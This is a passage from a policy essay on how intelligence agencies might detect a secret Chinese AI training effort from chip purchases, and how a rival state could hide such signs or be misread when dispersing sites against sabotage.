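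Mazarr nevertheless wants as much intelligence as possible on China's AI programmes, which suggests that the two positions conflict less than they appear. The danger of overreaction is a strong argument against drastic action based on purchases, but a fairly weak one against learning more. Purchases alone can easily cause fear, and intelligence about how the chips are being used could reduce it. At 31%, an agency would have good reason to direct more satellites and human sources at the developer, or to ask Beijing about it, because these steps would do little harm if the alarm were false.

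Spying also carries risks, however. IFP wants agencies to collect intelligence on Chinese laboratories' executives and computer systems. A laboratory that discovered the spying would struggle to tell whether it was meant to provide early warning or to steal trade secrets, a problem that AI Frontiers also raises.

### When the rival knows what outsiders watch

A rival can use a published list of signs to decide what to hide. Suppose China learned that analysts were watching orders for large networks and began buying the equipment through unrelated companies. If the chance of noticing such orders during a real effort fell from 60% to 20%, the likelihood ratio would drop from 6.5 to about 2. Finding no orders would also be much less reassuring, because it would cut the odds of an effort by only about an eighth instead of more than half.

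Buyers who know a threshold have a reason to stay just below it. A government could also spread false information to make its progress look slower, as AI Frontiers suggests, or divide its chips among small sites. Monitoring would still have some effect, because hiding its work would delay the rival or reduce the computing power it could use.

A rival might also hide sites to protect them from attack, so concealment would not prove that it had a secret training effort. Mazarr advises the United States to conceal and disperse parts of its own AI infrastructure so that it would survive a surprise attack. China could do the same for the same reason, especially in response to American proposals for sabotage. An analyst who treated every concealed site as a sign of a crash programme would then raise a false alarm over a precaution against sabotage.

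There is a good case for telling Beijing which kinds of chip concentration would alarm Washington. If Beijing wanted to show that it had no such programme, it would then know what to disclose, such as each large developer's share of the country's chips. IFP's proposal would keep the agencies' detailed instructions in a classified memorandum. That seems sensible for the methods, since a rival can evade the ones it knows about.
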